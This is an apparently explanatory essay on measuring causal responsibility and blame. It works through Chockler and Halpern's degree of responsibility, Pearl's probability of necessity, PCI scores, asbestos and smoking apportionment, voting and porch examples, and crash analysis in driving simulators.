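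An agent's beliefs about other people can also reduce his blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also discuss fishermen who all overfish until the stock collapses. Suppose there are ten fishermen and the stock collapses if three or more overfish. A fisherman who expects exactly two others to overfish has degree of blame 1 for joining in. If he expects all the others to overfish, his degree of blame is only 1/8, because seven of them would have to stop before he became pivotal.

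Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommend using the probabilities that the driver and the lazy doctor should have had. Their measure of blameworthiness differs from degree of blame, but it uses the same kind of epistemic state, and they say one can "plug in" whatever distribution seems most appropriate.

This works better for the doctor than for the driver. If the true chance of hitting someone on a drunken drive is one in a thousand, a driver with accurate beliefs has a degree of blame of at most 1/1000. Using what he knows after the accident raises it to nearly 1, but does the same for a careful, sober driver who unluckily hits a pedestrian, so neither number on its own distinguishes recklessness from bad luck.

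It is also unclear how to decide what someone should have believed. Shafer would require people's beliefs to take account of generally understood causal relations. For negligence, he looks to a person's obligations. In 1957 his father had to pay a neighbour $300 because the family's cows had got through a fence into the neighbour's corn. The fence was out of sight of the Shafers' house, but the two men had agreed that his father would maintain it. The relevant epistemic state would then be that of someone who had checked the fence as agreed.

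Few cases come with such a clear agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) surveys several accounts of when ignorance is itself blameworthy. One traces the ignorance back to an earlier "benighting act", such as the lazy doctor's decision not to read the warnings. We can apply the formula to that decision, using what the doctor believed at the time. If the doctor thought there was a 1/50 chance that not reading them would lead to this patient's death, the degree of blame is at most 1/50. If the possibility never came to mind, the degree is 0, and we have to look for an even earlier act. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that this search can end only with an act that the agent knew was wrong, which would make many ordinary judgments of blame mistaken.

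Most philosophers resist that conclusion. William FitzPatrick blames people directly for ignorance that results from vices such as laziness or arrogance, if we could reasonably have expected them to do better. On this view, we should judge the lazy doctor by what a more diligent doctor with the same abilities and opportunities would have believed. Neil Levy objects that people who don't see these traits as vices have no reason, from their own point of view, to correct them.

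FitzPatrick's example is Mr. Potter, a ruthless businessman who thinks his methods are permissible. If Potter knows what his methods do to people, the formula gives him a high degree of blame, because an epistemic state covers only the facts and how the world works, not beliefs about right and wrong. Moral ignorance therefore cannot lower the degree of blame. Zimmerman and Rosen would object, since they think blameless moral ignorance excuses just as factual ignorance does.

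An agent's degree of blame depends on which beliefs count as part of her epistemic state. In a case from George Sher, Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. A dispute keeps her there for several hours, she forgets about the dog, and she returns to find it unconscious. Her degree of blame is 0 if her epistemic state contains only what was on her mind, but high if it also contains what she would have remembered if asked.

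Philosophers called capacitarians would judge her by what she should and could have been aware of, given her abilities and circumstances. This standard can also distinguish the lazy doctor, who was able to read the warnings, from a child too young to understand what a gun does. Levy and Matthew Talbert suspect that people blame someone like Alessandra only because the bad result makes them mistake a memory lapse for a lack of concern. But in experiments by Samuel Murray and colleagues, people's judgments of such cases depended mainly on whether the person had an adequate opportunity to remember.

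## How does the probability of being a cause differ from a degree of causality?

A number between 0 and 1 can be the probability that an event was a cause, or it can measure how close a known cause was to being pivotal. Degree of blame combines the two by multiplying the degree of responsibility in each possible situation by the probability of that situation and adding the results. Two cases can therefore have the same degree of blame but differ in how likely the event was to be a cause and how close it was to being pivotal.

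Suppose Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, and everybody knows this. Now suppose two marksmen fire at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle held a live round and the other held a blank, and nobody knows which.

| | Suzy's throw | One marksman's shot |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it was a cause | 1 | 1/2 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1 or 0 |
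| Expected degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability that it was pivotal | 0 | 1/2 |

Inspecting the rifles would change the marksman's 1/2 to 1 or 0, but Suzy's 1/2 would not change, because there is nothing left to find out about the rocks. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw, whereas the prisoner would have had an even chance of surviving if the marksman had not fired. Someone who tells a court or a psychologist that a person was "half responsible" could be describing either case.

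An event that is pivotal in a situation has degree of responsibility 1 there, and any other cause has a degree above 0 and no higher than 1. Averaging over situations therefore gives a fixed order:

probability of being pivotal ≤ expected degree of responsibility ≤ probability of being a cause

In the story where Suzy considers four situations before she throws, these three quantities are, in order, 1/4, 1/2 or 5/8 (depending on whether we allow the odd contingency in which Billy misses), and 3/4. They are equal when the event is pivotal in every situation where it is a cause, as in the firing squad. The more overdetermination or preemption there is, the further apart they can be.

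Chockler and Halpern point out that we can also give the probability that someone has a particular degree of responsibility. Suzy certainly has degree 1/2, while the marksman has degree 1 with probability 1/2 and degree 0 otherwise. Both average 1/2, so the average alone does not distinguish them.

### What Joe's insecticide did to Glenn

Joe is a farmer whose spraying raises his neighbours' chance of a cold from 20% to 30%. If a neighbour catches a cold, Joe's degree of blame for it is 1/3. This is the probability that his spraying caused the cold, though it can be mistaken for a measure of partial contribution.

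In Chockler and Halpern's model, the neighbour, Glenn, has one of three levels of immunity. If I = 0, he catches a cold from anyone who has one. If I = 1, he catches it only if he also lives near a sprayed field, and if I = 2, he stays well in either case. With C for contact with a cold sufferer, S for spraying and CC for catching a cold, the equation is:

CC = 1 if C = 1 and either I = 0, or I = 1 and S = 1; otherwise CC = 0

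If everyone meets somebody with a cold, the rates of 20% and 30% mean that 20% of people have I = 0, 10% have I = 1 and 70% have I = 2. Given that Glenn is ill, the probability is 2/3 that I = 0 and 1/3 that I = 1. Joe's spraying has degree of responsibility 1 if I = 1 and 0 if I = 0, so his degree of blame is the probability that I = 1, which is 1/3. He therefore owes $100 of the $300 that a cold costs.

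Chockler and Halpern evidently swap the two models by mistake at this step. They write that the spraying is a cause in "the former" model, the one with I = 0, and not in "the latter". But under the equation, spraying matters only when I = 1. Their wording would also make Joe's degree of blame 2/3 and the damages $200, whereas they give 1/3 and $100.

So Joe caused either all of Glenn's cold or none of it. To get a partial degree as well, suppose a second farmer sprays next to Glenn's house, and either farmer's spray alone would infect someone with I = 1. If I = 1, each farmer then has degree of responsibility 1/2, so each farmer's expected degree is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, or $50. The 1/3 comes from our uncertainty about Glenn, while the 1/2 would remain even if we knew everything about him.

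### The probability of necessity

Judea Pearl's probability of necessity is the probability, given that the event and the outcome both occurred, that the outcome would not have occurred without the event. For an event X = x and an outcome Y = y:

PN = P(Y would not be y if X were x′ | X = x, Y = y)

This is the probability that the event was pivotal, given what happened. It is 1/3 for Joe, but 0 for each of the two farmers, because the other's spray would have been enough. Halpern and Pearl describe necessary causation as "related to but different from actual causality", and the two differ, for example, in cases of overdetermination like the farmers'.

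Statisticians like the probability of necessity because they can often calculate it from two rates. If r₁ is the rate of the outcome among people exposed to something and r₀ is the rate among people who are not, then:

PN = (r₁ − r₀) / r₁

For Joe's spraying, this is (30 − 20)/30 = 1/3. The formula assumes that there is no confounding, so the exposed people would have had the rate r₀ without the exposure. It also assumes monotonicity, which means that the exposure never protects anyone.

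The second assumption is easy to overlook. Suppose that the insecticide gives colds to 25% of the neighbours, all of whom would otherwise have stayed well, and prevents colds in another 15%, all of whom would otherwise have caught one. The overall rate still rises from 20% to 30%, but now 25 of every 30 colds would not have happened without the spray. Joe's probability of necessity is then 5/6, which we could not work out from the two rates alone.

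When both assumptions hold, the probability of necessity is above 1/2 exactly when the exposure more than doubles the risk. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) discusses this "doubling of risk" test in connection with *Sienkiewicz v. Greif*, a 2011 UK Supreme Court case. A person had developed mesothelioma after breathing asbestos both at work and in the general environment. Workplace exposure had multiplied the risk by only about 1.18, which corresponds to a probability of necessity of about 15%. The court still held the workplace exposure fully responsible because it had "materially increased the risk".

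Preemption causes more trouble. In one version of the bank example from Urbaniak and colleagues, the bank checks the credit of only 20% of women and 90% of men, and rejects everyone it does not check. Alice has bad credit and the bank rejects her. Given her sex and credit, the probability of necessity is 4.5% for sex and 18% for credit, although the bank probably never checked her credit. The figure for sex is so low because, if Alice were a man, the bank would most likely have checked her credit and she would have failed. The probability of necessity includes this hypothetical check, whereas the modified definition of actual causation allows us to hold fixed the fact that Alice did not fail a check.

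### A worker who smoked and breathed asbestos

Luo and colleagues' main example most clearly shows the difference between a probability, a degree and a share of the total. A worker who smoked and was exposed to asbestos develops lung cancer. Hilt and colleagues reported in 1986 that the risk of lung cancer was 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both.

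We assume that there is no confounding and that neither exposure ever prevents cancer. If the worker had not smoked, the risk would have been 0.67% instead of 4.51%, so the probability of necessity for smoking is (4.51 − 0.67)/4.51, or about 85%. Without asbestos exposure, the risk would have been 0.95%, so the probability of necessity for asbestos is (4.51 − 0.95)/4.51, or about 79%, and the two probabilities add up to 164%.

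The two probabilities can correctly add up to more than 100% because many cancers need both exposures, and such a cancer counts towards both. But a court that wants to divide the damages between a tobacco company and an employer cannot use 85% and 79% as shares.

Luo and colleagues therefore sort workers with both exposures into types, according to which combinations of exposures would have given them cancer. The table below gives their bounds on the probability of each type, given that the worker has cancer, along with the degrees of responsibility and the shares that their main rule assigns. In each of the last two columns, the value for smoking comes first and the value for asbestos second.

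| The worker would get cancer | Probability | Degrees of responsibility | Luo and colleagues' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| only with both exposures | 66.7–78.9% | 1 and 1 | 50% and 50% |
| whenever he smokes, and only then | 6.2–18.4% | 1 and 0 | 100% and 0% |
| whenever he breathes asbestos, and only then | 0–12.2% | 0 and 1 | 0% and 100% |
| with either exposure or both | 0–12.2% | 1/2 and 1/2 | 50% and 50% |
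| in any case | 2.7% | 0 and 0 | 0% and 0% |

The four rates give how many people would get cancer from smoking alone and how many from asbestos alone, but not how many people belong to both groups, so most of the probabilities are ranges.

Averaging the shares over the types gives 51.77% for smoking, 45.57% for asbestos and 2.66% for the worker's background risk. These figures are exact, even though the probabilities of the types are not. If one more worker in a hundred would have got cancer from either exposure, we must remove one worker from each single-exposure type and add one to the type that needs both, to match the rates. Smoking and asbestos then each lose one full share and gain two halves, so their averages stay the same.

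Luo and colleagues do not calculate each exposure's expected degree of responsibility for the worker's cancer, but the same types are enough to do so. Each exposure has degree 1 if the cancer needed both, and 1/2 if either alone would have caused it. Let q be the unknown probability that either alone would have caused it, which lies between 0 and 12.2%. The expected degree is then 85.1% + q/2 for smoking, or about 85–91%, and 78.9% + q/2 for asbestos, or about 79–85%. The probability of having been a cause at all could be as high as about 97% for smoking and 91% for asbestos.

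These calculations assume that when either exposure would have been enough, both contributed to the tumour. The types record only what would have happened under each combination of exposures, so they are the same whether both contributed or smoking preempted asbestos by starting the tumour before asbestos could. If there was preemption, asbestos was not a cause and its degree in that row should be 0.

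The shares also depend on the choice of rule. Luo and colleagues try a rule that gives part of the responsibility for every cancer to the worker's own vulnerability, which gives smoking 32.55% and asbestos 30.07%. Another rule treats exposing workers to asbestos as more blameworthy than smoking, and raises the share for asbestos to between 56.19% and 57.41%. Changing the rule moves the result by more than ten percentage points, while the uncertainty in the data moves it by little more than one. Luo and colleagues leave open how to choose a rule, and the choice can't be made from incidence rates. The probabilities of necessity don't depend on such a choice, but they also don't divide responsibility among the causes.

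### Averaging over contingencies

Pearl also defined the probability of actual causation as the probability, given the evidence, that the context is one in which the event was an actual cause. In his example, a traveller in the desert has two enemies. One puts cyanide in the traveller's canteen, and the other, unaware of this, shoots the canteen and empties it. The traveller is later found dead, either of poison he drank before the shot or of thirst.

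If a toxicologist finds cyanide in the body, the probability that the poisoner's act was a cause is 1 and the probability for the shooter is 0. If there is no cyanide, the probabilities are reversed. Given that both enemies acted, the probability of necessity is 0 for each whatever the toxicologist finds, because the other would have killed the traveller anyway.

Urbaniak and colleagues think that 1 and 0 are too extreme here, and that the enemy whose plan failed should score above 0. Their measure, Probabilistic Causal Impact (PCI), changes the test for being a cause. Halpern's definitions require only that the outcome depend on the event under some suitable contingency. PCI instead averages over contingencies, so an event scores higher if the outcome depends on it under many of them.

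1. Pick at random some variables to hold at their actual values. The analyst decides how likely each selection is.
2. Change the candidate cause and see whether the outcome disappears.
3. Put the candidate cause back and see whether the outcome occurs.
4. Repeat this many times. The score is the proportion of trials that pass both tests.

When cyanide was the cause of death, the variables we may hold fixed in assessing the poisoner are the cyanide path, which was active, and the thirst path, which was not. Urbaniak and colleagues give a weight of 1/3 to holding neither, 1/6 to holding each one alone and 1/3 to holding both. If we hold only the thirst path inactive and remove the poison, the traveller lives, which scores 1. If we hold the cyanide path active, with or without the thirst path, he dies whatever the poisoner does, which scores 0. If we hold neither and remove the poison, he lives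 only if the shooter does not shoot. PCI gives shooting and not shooting equal probability, regardless of what the shooter actually did, so this selection scores 1/2. The total is 1/6 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

The shooter's score in the same case is 5/24, so PCI ranks the poisoner first but still gives the shooter a positive score. Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, PCI gives a positive score to all actual causes and to nothing else. The shooter was not an actual cause, and his score is positive only because the calculation also covers cases in which the poisoner did nothing, although we know the poisoner acted. PCI therefore mixes probability with degree again, and a reader cannot tell which of them produced the 5/24.

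The scores for the enemy whose plan failed also depend on how the other enemy's action is sampled. Urbaniak and colleagues write that the two tests in a trial use the same value for that action, but with their equations the shooter gets 5/24 only if each test draws the value separately. If the tests share one value, his score is 1/6.

In a second version of the story, the poison kills with a probability of only 1/10. If the traveller drinks it and it kills him, Pearl's probability that the poisoner was a cause is still 1, but the poisoner's PCI score falls from 1/3 to 5/24. When the traveller dies of thirst and the poison would not have killed him, the shooter's score is 1/2. Urbaniak and colleagues count both results in PCI's favour, because they think that someone who used an unreliable method is less responsible than someone whose method was sure to work.

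As Urbaniak and colleagues explain, the score falls to 5/24 because the new model has an extra variable, for whether the cyanide was fatal. This variable adds more selections to the average, which cuts the weight of the selection that scores 1 for the poisoner from 1/6 to 1/12. The calculation doesn't use the probability of 1/10, because it treats the poison as known to have been fatal. The poisoner would get the same 5/24 with a poison that was certain to kill, if the model included the extra variable.

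We can accept the intuition about weak poison without PCI. Before he acted, the poisoner had at most one chance in ten of killing the traveller, so his degree of blame relative to his beliefs at that time is at most 1/10. After the toxicologist's report, it is certain that he was a cause. The weakness of the poison should be counted in the probability, and it is hard to see why it should also lower the degree of causality.

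Urbaniak and colleagues use a similar example to argue that contingencies should be weighted. A man drops a match two hundred feet from a petrol station, and it sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel. The squirrel runs to the station and starts a blaze. They find him less responsible than a man who drops a match beside the pump. Here too, the obvious difference is what each man could have expected.

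The stronger argument for PCI is that it can handle more variables. With n variables to hold fixed or not, there are 2ⁿ selections, so searching them all soon becomes impossible. On a scaled-up version of the rock-throwing story, the exact search ran out of time at 17 variables. PCI could handle somewhere between 73 and 145 variables within an hour, and at 89 variables it still identified the correct causes 85% of the time.

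PCI can miss a cause, as its inventors admit. If only one selection in a million reveals that the outcome depends on an event, the event's score will be tiny, and a sample of a few thousand trials will probably give it 0. An exact search would find that selection and count the event as a cause. In the worst case, finding such a selection by sampling takes as long as checking every one. The problem is often milder, because holding an irrelevant variable fixed changes nothing, so if one selection reveals the dependence, many others usually do too. The rock-throwing test was favourable in this respect, since adding more variables to a revealing selection never hid the dependence.

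### Chance in the context and chance in the mechanism

Halpern and Pearl use deterministic equations and represent uncertainty by assigning probabilities to contexts. This works for the marksmen example, since the bullet was in one of the rifles before anyone fired. It also works for Glenn's cold if something about his body had already determined whether he would catch one without the spray.

But perhaps nothing settled in advance whether the spray would make a difference, and each neighbour simply had a 20% chance of a cold without it and a 30% chance with it. Shafer imagines an ideal observer called Nature, who sees everything a human-like witness could see and predicts everything a human-like scientist could predict, but still cannot foresee everything. In Chockler and Halpern's model, Nature would know Glenn's immunity and could say in advance whether the spray would make the difference.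 If the chance lies in the mechanism instead, Nature would know only the 20% and 30% chances.

The rates of illness are the same under both descriptions, so counting colds cannot show which is right, but the 1/3 means something different in each. If the chance lies in the context, there is a fact about whether Glenn would have fallen ill anyway, and 1/3 is the probability that he would not. If the chance lies in the mechanism, there may be no such fact, and we may be able to say only that the spray raised his chance of a cold by ten percentage points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* surveys theories that start from the idea that causes change the probabilities of their effects. Such theories can use this kind of rise, but degree of responsibility can't, because it counts the changes needed before the outcome would definitely have depended on the event.

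The two descriptions also support different ways of compensating the neighbours. If the chance lies in the context, paying $100 to everyone with a cold underpays the third whom Joe made ill and compensates the other two thirds, whom he did not harm. We would pay this way only because we cannot tell the two groups apart. If the chance lies in the mechanism, Joe did the same thing to every neighbour, sick or well, and paying each of them $30 for the added risk seems right in principle.

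A modeller can always move chance from the mechanism into the context by adding a hidden variable, as Urbaniak and colleagues do with the coin toss that decides whether the weak poison kills. Every question about what would have happened then has an answer, but the answer depends on how the modeller defines the hidden variable. The rates of 20% and 30% fit a model in which the insecticide harms 10% of people and protects nobody, but they also fit one in which it harms 25% and protects 15%. Joe's probability of necessity is 1/3 in the first model and 5/6 in the second. If nothing really determines in advance what would have happened, neither figure is the true one.

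Urbaniak and colleagues mention an alternative from the philosopher Sander Beckers, who in 2025 proposed models in which a mechanism can produce any of several values, without assigning them probabilities. He distinguishes causes that must make a difference, however the mechanism turns out, from causes that only might. Joe's spraying is the second kind, since it might have made the difference to Glenn's cold. This approach avoids inventing a fact about what would have happened, but it doesn't provide the number a court would need to set damages.

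Even when some fact settled the outcome in advance, the degree of blame can depend on whether a contingency may change that fact. Chockler and Halpern's figure of 1/3 requires Glenn's immunity to be held fixed. If immunity were an ordinary endogenous variable, then under the original definition a contingency could change it from I = 0 to I = 1. That one change would make Joe's spraying pivotal, so the spraying would have degree of responsibility 1/2 for a cold that Glenn was going to catch anyway. Joe's degree of blame would rise to 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3, and the damages to $200. Under the modified definition, his degree of blame would stay at 1/3, because raising Glenn's immunity to I = 2 would have prevented the cold by itself, so the spraying is not part of the cause when I = 0.

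## Which intuitions about shared outcomes does degree of responsibility capture or miss?

Chockler and Halpern think that we can judge a definition of responsibility only by how useful it is, especially how well it captures our intuitions, and that none is simply right or wrong. They found no collection of test cases for responsibility like the many puzzles philosophers had invented for causation, so they tried their measure on elections, thrown rocks and some legal examples.

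The measure matches intuition well when an outcome has more causes than it needs. A winning voter's degree of responsibility falls from 1 in a 6–5 election to 1/6 in an 11–0 election, where the winner has more votes than he needs. In Chockler's hardware verification example, a specification requires p or q to be true in every state, and both are true in every state. Each then has degree 1/2, which fits the intuition that both play some role.

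A backup also lowers the degree of responsibility, as long as the modeller rules out unreasonable contingencies. Suzy's degree is 1 if she throws alone, and 1/2 if Billy's rock is just behind hers. Billy's degree is 0 because his rock arrives too late, like that of the people who voted for Mr. G. This may seem too lenient, since Billy did his best to break the bottle, but his degree of blame can still be above 0 if he thought Suzy might miss.

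There is also some evidence that degree of responsibility is useful in practice. Chockler reports that in Intel's verification framework, ranking the parts of a circuit by their approximate degree of responsibility gave better results than refining the circuit by hand.

### When everyone is pivotal

Chockler and Halpern themselves raise a harder case. One person votes for Mr. B in an election he wins 1–0, and another votes for him in an election he wins 100–99. Both voters have degree 1, since either could have made Mr. B lose by switching. But the second voter might protest that ninety-nine other people voted for Mr. B too. The formula can't reflect this, because k depends only on how many changes are needed to make a vote pivotal, not on how many other votes are pivotal already.

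A similar problem arises when Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If the bottle breaks only when both rocks hit it, each child has degree of responsibility 1. If one rock is enough and both hit at once, each has degree 1/2. The degrees depend on what each child could have prevented, and when both rocks are needed, either child could have saved the bottle alone. But one might expect the opposite, since each child supplied only half of what was needed in the first case and all of it in the second. Whether being necessary or being sufficient makes something more of a cause is a wider philosophical question.

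Both objections treat the degree as a share of the result, but degrees don't add up to 1. We can turn them into shares by dividing each one by the total:

| Case | Degree of each cause | Total | Share of each cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 election | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100–99 election | 1 | 100 | 1/100 |
| 6–5 election | 1 | 6 | 1/6 |
| 11–0 election | 1/6 | 11/6 | 1/11 |
| Two rocks, both needed | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
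| Two rocks, either enough | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The shares distinguish the 1–0 election from the 100–99 election, but they no longer distinguish the two cases with rocks.

Felsenthal and Machover (2008), in *A Note on Measuring Voters' Responsibility*, argue that we should measure each voter's absolute responsibility first and derive shares from it. They imagine three people who all vote for a proposal. By symmetry, each has a third of the total responsibility, whether the rule is simple majority or unanimity. But they think each person is more responsible under unanimity, because any one of them could have blocked the proposal alone. We can't recover this difference from the shares.

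Felsenthal and Machover measure a supporter's responsibility by the probability that their vote would be critical, given that the proposal passes. In the version they prefer, the actual opponents still vote no, and every combination of votes among the supporters is equally likely. This gives each of the three voters 1/2 under majority rule and 1 under unanimity, which matches Chockler and Halpern's degrees. It also gives 1 to each of Mr. B's supporters in the 100–99 election. The voter who protests is therefore right about having a small share, but switching that one vote would still have changed the result.

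Chockler and Halpern accept that a more refined measure may be useful here and mention work on one based on the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

Shares are still necessary for dividing a fixed reward or fine, but a party's share can shrink when its contribution grows. Suppose 11 units of a toxin are enough to kill the fish in a river. One firm dumps 6 units, another dumps 5, and five small firms dump 1 each. Under a rival measure by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, whose scores add up to 1, the largest firm's share is 11/23. If that firm takes over a small one and dumps its unit as well, its share falls to 17/36, so it pays less of the fine despite dumping more. Felsenthal and Machover compare such divisions to fitting "a square peg into a round hole", because people's contributions overlap and shares of a fine can't.

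Chockler and Halpern's degrees avoid this reversal. The largest firm has degree 1 and every other firm has degree 1/2, both before and after the takeover, so the largest firm's share of the total rises from 1/4 to 2/7. However, the firm that dumps 5 units has the same degree as a firm that dumps 1.

### The porch that bears 999 pounds

Chockler and Halpern discuss the size of contributions with another example. A porch that can hold up to 999 pounds collapses after one person leaves 900 pounds of garbage on it and another adds 100 pounds. They write that both people have degree 1/2, although intuitively the first should bear more responsibility. They suggest giving each variable a weight, such as the number of pounds, and using this formula:

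degree of responsibility = wt(X) / (wt(W) + wt(X))

Here wt(X) is the weight of the candidate cause, and wt(W) is the total weight of the lightest set W that satisfies AC2.

The figure of 1/2 is a mistake. The porch would have carried 900 pounds without the second person's garbage, and 100 pounds without the first person's. Both loads are but-for causes, so k = 0 and each has degree 1 under Chockler and Halpern's own definition. The weighted formula also gives each load degree 1, because W can be empty and so have weight 0, which makes the ratios 900/900 and 100/100.

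The example works if either load alone would break the porch, as when the porch can bear only 99 pounds. Each load is then pivotal when the other is absent, so both have degree of responsibility 1/2 without weights. With weights, the larger load has degree 900/(100 + 900) = 0.9 and the smaller has 100/(900 + 100) = 0.1. The table also includes a porch of intermediate strength, and each person is assumed to dump either the whole load or nothing.

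| The porch can bear | Unweighted: 900 and 100 pounds | Weighted: 900 and 100 pounds |
|---|---|---|
| 99 pounds | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| 500 pounds | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 999 pounds | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

As the porch gets stronger, the smaller load's unweighted degree goes from 1/2 to 0 and then up to 1. The 500-pound porch would have collapsed under the larger load alone but not under the smaller one alone, so the smaller load is not a cause and its degree is 0. The 999-pound porch would not have collapsed without both loads, so the smaller load's degree is 1.

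Chockler and Halpern make a similar slip in a legal example. A throws a lit cigarette near a forest and starts a small fire. As it is going out, B pours oil on it, and the forest burns down. Chockler and Halpern suppose that B would not have started a fire without seeing A's, and they give A's act a degree of responsibility of only 1/2. But under that assumption, there would have been no forest fire without A's cigarette, so the degree should be 1. Both slips suggest that it is natural to give two contributors half each, even for people who have defined a measure that doesn't do so.

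The preprint of Chockler and Halpern's paper gives the same figures for the porch example. Halpern's later restatement replaces the example with voters who control blocks of votes, and Chockler's restatement leaves it out, but neither mentions the mistake.

One of Halpern's new examples has the same structure as the 999-pound porch. Two voters with blocks of 8 and 3 votes support Mr. B, and a third voter with 10 votes supports Mr. G. Mr. B wins 11–10 and needs both blocks. Halpern thinks many people would find it reasonable to give both of his supporters degree 1. If so, it should also be reasonable to give degree 1 to both people who overloaded the porch, since either could have saved it. The first person dumped nine tenths of the load, but degree of responsibility doesn't measure each person's share of the load.

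We can also account for the size of each person's contribution without adding weights, by dividing the garbage into ten 100-pound sacks, nine of them from the first person. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) analyses a version of the measure that scores agents instead of single events, based partly on how much each agent participates in the cause. For the 99-pound porch, the cause under the modified definition is all ten sacks together, since any one of them would break it, and nine of them are the first person's. For the 999-pound porch, each sack is a cause by itself, so the two people again have the same degree of responsibility.

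### Ten voters or one block

Degree of responsibility can change when we describe the same events with different variables. Chockler and Halpern show this with the 11–0 election. They keep one voter's variable and replace the other ten with a single variable that records how all ten voted. Switching five of those ten votes now counts as one change instead of five, so the remaining voter's degree rises from 1/6 to 1/2.

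The degree of responsibility also depends on which values a variable can take. In another of Halpern's examples, two voters with blocks of 8 and 3 votes both support Mr. B, and nobody opposes him. If they can't split their blocks, the first voter decides the election alone and the second has degree 0. If they can, the second voter becomes pivotal when the first splits 4–4, so the second voter's degree is 1/2. Halpern notes that it would still be 1/2 if the second voter had one vote and the first had 1,000.

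Chockler and Halpern suggest that appropriate weights would solve the problem with Y. To restore the remaining voter's degree of 1/6, Y needs a weight of 5. The obvious weight of 10, one for each voter in Y, gives 1/(10 + 1) = 1/11. In a 7–4 election, where a winning voter should have degree 1/2, Y needs a weight of 1. The correct weight is the number of votes in Y that would have to change. We have to count those votes before we can choose the weight, so the weights add nothing to the original measure.

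The weighted formula also doesn't reduce to the original definition when every weight is 1, although Chockler and Halpern state that it does. In the finer rock-throwing model, holding BH at its actual value adds nothing under the original definition, but adds 1 to the weight of W under the weighted formula. Suzy's degree of responsibility is therefore 1 under the original definition and 1/2 under the weighted formula.

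Halpern's later weighted formula defines the degree of responsibility as 1/(1 + the total weight of the variables that have to change), so the result depends on the unit of weight. For the 99-pound porch, the larger and smaller loads have degrees 1/101 and 1/901 in pounds, but 1/2 and 1/10 in hundreds of pounds. The 2004 formula gives 0.9 and 0.1 in either unit. Halpern doubts that weights capture all our intuitions, and points out that the modeller has to supply the weights.

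He also suggests counting how many of the possible changes would make an event pivotal. The voter with 8 votes could instead give Mr. B anything from 0 to 7 of them. The voter with 3 votes is pivotal if that number is 3, 4 or 5, so this voter's degree is 3/8. With blocks of 1,000 votes and 1 vote, the smaller voter's degree would be only 1/1000, which seems much more reasonable than 1/2. This method needs no weights, but it still depends on the list of possible values. If the first voter could split the 8 votes only into blocks of four, one of the two possible changes would make the second voter pivotal, and the degree would be 1/2.

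Halpern defends model-dependence on the grounds that it lets people argue about which description is right. This defence is less convincing for the 11–0 election, because both models describe the same votes and the same rule for choosing a winner, so we can't choose between them by finding out more about what happened.

A sensible policy would be to give each thing that could have changed independently its own variable. Ten people who make up their own minds would get ten variables, and a party boss who casts ten votes would get one. The difference between 1/6 and 1/2 is then meaningful, because it reflects how many people would have had to decide differently.

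### Small changes and large ones

Counting changes also ignores how large each change is. This matters in engineering, where many quantities vary continuously. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, used degrees of responsibility to explain why a simulated self-driving car crashed. In their model, each obstacle on the track is either present or absent, and its degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of a minimal set of obstacles that the crash depended on.

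Many obstacles can have the same degree under this measure. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, therefore let the obstacles move and define a distance-weighted degree of responsibility:

distance-weighted degree = 1/(1 + d)

For each obstacle, d is the distance from the original arrangement to the nearest one in which that obstacle has moved and the outcome is different. The modeller chooses how to measure distance. If no such arrangement exists, the degree is 0.

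In the motivating example, removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented the crash, so all five have degree 1 under the older measure. The distance-weighted degrees, estimated from 200 random rearrangements, are 0.36, 0.38, 0.55, 0.90 and 0.66. By the formula, the obstacle with degree 0.90 needed a rearrangement of about 0.11 units, while the one with degree 0.36 needed about 1.78. The three obstacles with the highest degrees are the ones that would have caused the same crash with nothing else on the track.

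The new measure, distance-weighted degree, captures the intuition that an event is more responsible if a slight change to it would have prevented the outcome. Yaacov and colleagues also used it to search for a minimal set of obstacles that was enough to reproduce a crash. They tested it on 1,500 crashes in two driving simulators, with 10 to 14 obstacles on the track. Searches that ranked the obstacles by distance-weighted degree needed fewer simulation runs than searches that ranked them by the older measure.

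They also tested how early each ranking covered all possible explanations of a crash. The new ranking scored higher in 74 of 75 comparisons and tied in the other. But the older method only removed obstacles, while the new one moved them, so the tests don't show how much of the improvement came from the formula.

Yaacov and colleagues present the older measure as a special case of theirs, in which the distance is the number of variables in the cause, but we have to subtract 1 from that count to recover the older values. Otherwise, a but-for cause would have d = 1 and a degree of 1/2 instead of 1, and each voter in the 11–0 election would have a degree of 1/7 instead of 1/6. With an ordinary distance, every real change has d above 0, so no event can have a degree of exactly 1, and we can no longer tell from the degree alone whether an event was pivotal.

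The degrees also depend on the unit of distance. Switching from metres to centimetres would lower all of them but keep their order. If a model includes both positions and speeds, even the order can depend on how we compare a metre with a mile per hour.

Weighting by distance doesn't solve the porch problem. If each person could have dumped any amount, either could have saved the porch, which can hold 999 pounds, by dumping one pound less. With d measured in pounds, both people have a distance-weighted degree of 1/2, the figure Chockler and Halpern gave by mistake. An engineer who wants the smallest fix can accept this tie, since taking a pound off either load would be enough. The tie doesn't help someone who thinks the person who dumped 900 pounds should pay more.

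## How do other accounts measure how much a cause contributed?

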